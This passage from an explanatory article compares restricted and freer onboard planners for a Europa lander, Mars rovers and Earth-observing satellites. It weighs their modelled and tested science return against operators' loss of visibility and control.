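Here b is the energy in the battery, u is the number of points earned per unit of energy, and n is the number of tasks. Waiting for Earth uses g units of energy and replanning uses r. The probability that a task fails, F, is the sum of X, R and E, the probabilities of a failure that flexible execution, replanning or Earth, respectively, has to fix. D is the value of discoveries that only the replanning lander can use.

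The studies assume that one task in ten fails, and that flexible execution fixes 30 percent of the failures, replanning another 42 percent and people on Earth the remaining 28 percent. If replanning used no energy and the lander discovered nothing, flexible execution alone would retain 0.03 / 0.072, or 42 percent, of the gain that the two methods together achieve over the ground strategy. The battery size and the energy used while waiting cancel out, so this ratio depends only on the assumed share of failures that each method can fix. Nobody has tested that assumption by digging on Europa.

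The results change greatly when the formulas include discoveries and the energy used for waiting and replanning. In an illustrative case, a lander has a 50-unit battery and 50 tasks that each use one unit of energy, with one point per unit. Waiting for Earth uses 4 units and replanning uses 1. The formulas give 9 points for the static plan, 30 for the ground strategy, 36 for flexible execution and 42.3 for replanning, or 54.3 if the lander also makes discoveries worth 12 points.

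| Fixed sequence used for comparison | Retained, with no discoveries | Retained, with discoveries worth 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first failure | 81% | 60% |
| Waits for Earth after each failure | 49% | 25% |

The same restricted planner retains 25 to 81 percent of the benefit, depending on the fixed sequence it is compared with. A report that a restricted planner keeps most of the benefit means little unless it describes that sequence. The second row is the fairer comparison, since real missions don't stop at the first failure.

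The teams also simulated each strategy 50 times in every scenario. The energy each task used varied around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. On average, the strategies finished in the order the formulas predict, with replanning first and static last. The papers plot these averages but don't print the numbers, so the simulations don't give an exact value for the measure.

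The results do show that extra energy increases science return unevenly. When every task used 10 percent less energy than expected, the ground strategy improved considerably because the energy saved was enough for one more complete cycle of sampling and reporting. Flexible execution was further from completing another cycle and gained less, so its lead over the ground strategy shrank. When tasks used 10 percent more energy, the ground strategy hardly changed. The replanning lander had less energy for promising samples, but it could still switch to tasks that used less energy, such as a panorama or seismic measurements. A restricted planner could do that too if people had put those tasks on its list.

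The simulations leave out some of the worst outcomes. For example, every repair eventually succeeds, and a failed dig never damages the arm. Wang and colleagues note that such damage could reduce what the lander can do afterward or rule out some activities. This matters for the comparison because a planner that is free to keep digging has more chances to damage the arm.

### Targets that nobody had seen

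A list of approved activities is least useful in a place that nobody on Earth has seen. Curiosity's team faces this problem whenever it plans a sol before images from the last drive arrive. Doran, Rebbapragada and colleagues warn in *Scientist-Guided Autonomy for Self-Reliant Rovers* that contact may become less regular as the orbiters that relay the rovers' data get older.

The Self-Reliant Rovers project at JPL tested a much freer approach. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Self-reliant rovers for increased mission productivity* that the project aimed to let missions move faster than people on Earth could react. *Pathogen* (Russino, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes the planner and a test with a real rover in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor area where the team had built geological scenes. The team multiplied all distances by eight to imitate a larger region and based the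 timing of radio contacts on the orbit of a real Mars satellite.

Three scientists from Curiosity's mission chose ten locations to survey. They gave the rover goals instead of a list of activities, and the planner could also reward useful combinations. For instance, a goal might be worth 10 points after three images of layered rock, plus 2 for each further image, up to a maximum of 14 points for five images. The rover chose its own route and when to drive, observe and sleep. It changed the route when drives took longer than predicted, when the scientists added goals, and when its image analysis suggested another observation.

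The rover surveyed all ten locations in 6 sols. The team estimated that a rover operated like Curiosity would have needed 28 sols. They also estimated that the self-reliant rover could survey 11 locations in a week, compared with 3 for the rover operated like Curiosity. The scientists would sometimes have picked different observations, but they judged that the rover had surveyed every location well enough.

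Nobody tested a restricted planner in the Mars Yard, but its score would probably have been close to zero. The team estimated that the Curiosity-style rover can survey at most one location per planning cycle, because people have to see each place before they choose what to observe there. A restricted planner could start a drive early or run an extra weather observation, but the rover would still have to wait for those choices. About nine of the 28 sols contributed little to the survey for this reason. Even a planner that made full use of all nine would save only about 41 percent of the 22 sols that the freer rover saved.

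The comparison probably overstates the freer rover's advantage. The 28 sols are an estimate that depends largely on the limit of one location per cycle. The 6 sols are a composite, because the team saved the rover's state and restarted from the last good point when the software failed. On Mars, some of those failures would have added a sol or more. The 28-sol estimate also assumes that people choose all the observations, although Curiosity already had software that could choose some targets.

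### Approving a rule instead of a list

That software is AEGIS, which has run on the Opportunity and Curiosity rovers. Russino and colleagues describe it as letting a rover find nearby targets that match scientists' criteria. Unlike the Mars Yard results, AEGIS is evidence from flight that people can approve a choice of target without seeing the target.

Suppose a team wants to measure pale rock after a drive but doesn't know where the rover will stop. The team can't approve specific rocks in advance, but it can approve a rule such as "measure the largest pale rock within reach", which works wherever the drive ends. People still approve the instrument, the kind of measurement and the time it may take, so the software chooses only where to point the instrument. If it picks an uninteresting rock, the rover loses the time for one measurement. The command templates in VAMOS involve the same trade-off.

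A rule of this kind covers only what people thought to describe. If the most interesting rock at the next stop is dark and thinly layered, a rover following a rule that favors pale rock will pass over it. AEGIS also gives scientists less ability to specify how many targets of each kind they want, which they could do with the goals used in the Mars Yard.

The Europa lander has a rule that controls a series of choices. It takes up to three samples at each site, but moves to the next site as soon as a sample shows no signs of life. Each site can produce four patterns of results: a negative first sample, a negative second, a negative third, or three positives. Over three sites, that makes 4³ = 64 possible histories. Writing these out would take many branches, but people can read the rule in a few seconds and check that the lander would act sensibly in every case.

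Rules can also describe what scientists are trying to find out. Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, gave a rover hypotheses about how a field site on Earth had formed and instruments to test them. They report that this yielded more science from each set of commands. A rover with hypotheses can identify an important rock that nobody described in advance. However, people have to approve a chain of reasoning, which is harder to check than a rule that favors pale rocks.

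### The case for freer planners

Maderna and Giordana of AIKO, an Italian company that develops autonomy software for satellites, make the most direct argument against approved options. They call purely reactive systems short-sighted because such systems respond to the immediate situation without considering the mission's goals or later problems. They count VAMOS among the systems that mainly repair schedules made on the ground.

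The criticism applies only partly to VAMOS. Its thresholds protect later work, but the satellite can't revise its later plans after an unexpected event such as a fire.

AIKO's planner takes in goals and works out the activities itself. Some goals are permanent, such as keeping the battery charged, and others are image requests with a time limit. The plan leaves many start times open, and a second program sets them as events unfold. In one example, clouds lead the satellite to take images less often, which saves energy, and it uses the surplus to extend the observation. Maderna and Giordana say that the planner outperformed ordinary ground planning in simulation, but they give no figures. A planner limited to approved options could also have handled their example, since the satellite used the surplus to extend an activity already in the plan.

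Their argument is stronger for large groups of satellites, because operators who had to prepare alternatives for every satellite would have more work as the group grew. *Onboard Planning and Scheduling for Autonomous Satellite Operations Towards Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Maderna and Morgese, 2026) describes a ground system that only distributes requests, by auction, and leaves the detailed planning to each satellite. Because the satellites contact the ground at different times, a simulated stand-in bids for each one, based on how soon the satellite could take the image, how busy it is and how much energy and memory it has. In tests with up to 150 satellites and 3,450 requests, an ordinary laptop could finish the auction well within one ground contact.

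These auction results come from simulation. Parts of the onboard software flew in demonstrations between 2023 and 2026. Those flights show that some of the parts work in orbit, but not how much more a satellite achieves with the whole planner. Maderna and Morgese expect the first test of the complete system in 2027.

Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub want to replace the planner's search with a learned rule. In *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, they used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to train a program that picks a satellite's next image. The program chooses among the next few requests along the satellite's path, and if the image succeeds, its reward is the request's priority.

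Earlier learned programs made decisions at fixed intervals. If a satellite running one decided once a minute and needed only 25 seconds to turn and take an image, it would wait for the other 35. The new program decides again as soon as it has taken the image or the chance to take it has passed. In training, a reward counts for less the more time passes before the program earns it, so the program learns to prefer quicker tasks when priorities are similar.

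Stephenson and colleagues report that, in a detailed simulation, the program was competitive with the best schedule an optimizer could find in advance. It also learned to manage a limited battery, which their optimizer couldn't model properly. Once trained, it needs little computing power, so it could suit the weak processors that have limited other onboard planners.

Like the planner on Earth Observing-1, this program can only choose among requests that operators have sent, with priorities that operators have set. But people have to approve its choices differently, because an engineer can trace why Perseverance's planner dropped an activity, while a trained network doesn't contain a list of steps to read. Stephenson and colleagues point to earlier work that puts a "shield" around such programs to block unsafe actions, and to mathematical proofs that the shield keeps the satellite safe. A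 shield can stop the satellite from draining its battery, but operators can't use it to check whether the satellite chose the right image.

### The operators' reply

Developers of freer planners have raised many of the operators' objections themselves. Russino and colleagues expect the Europa lander to produce more science overall, but they also expect teams used to rules and flowcharts to see less of how it makes decisions and to have less influence over particular actions. A team that has to explain a lost instrument may not think the extra science is worth that loss of visibility and control.

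Goals are also easy to get wrong. The team ran the Europa software through 12 scenarios, including a sudden loss of battery charge, slow heating and samples with no signs of life. It met most of the success criteria, but the tests showed that some task values and limits on what data the lander could send didn't match the designers' intentions. In the Mars Yard project, points alone couldn't express some basic requirements, so the programmers had to add separate rules to reject any plan that missed a radio contact or let the battery fall too low. The planner also couldn't detect that a target was unreachable, so it could keep sending the rover toward a rock in the middle of a sand trap.

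Freer planners change the operators' work without removing it. For the Europa lander, the team would write a model of the mission, simulate many possible outcomes, find out why the bad ones happened, adjust the model and repeat until they were satisfied or ran out of time. This resembles checking approved options, but the team would be adjusting values and limits whose effects are harder to foresee. Maderna and Giordana likewise expect operators to spend their time assessing goals before uplink and reconstructing the planner's decisions afterward. They argue that the total effort would still fall sharply because nobody would write a detailed plan, but they don't measure the reduction.

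Operators also have little flight experience to rely on, which is another reason for caution. Russino and colleagues count very few missions on which software controlled most of a spacecraft's activities, and they describe all but Perseverance as relatively simple or limited in scope and duration. The CASPER planner ran on Earth Observing-1 and, for over a year, on IPEX, a small experimental satellite. The planning software for the Europa lander had a limited trial on ASTERIA, another small satellite. Modest forms of flexibility have been used more widely. The Spitzer and James Webb space telescopes both adjust their timing when, for example, finding a guide star takes more or less time than planned.

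The Europa design lets operators adjust how much freedom the lander has during the mission. They can set a "ground hold" that stops the lander at certain points until people have reviewed its results, or remove the holds and let it complete several rounds of sampling alone. Each hold lets scientists help decide where to dig next, but if it falls at the start of a radio blackout, the lander may wait nearly two days for a reply while its heaters and electronics drain a battery it can't recharge.
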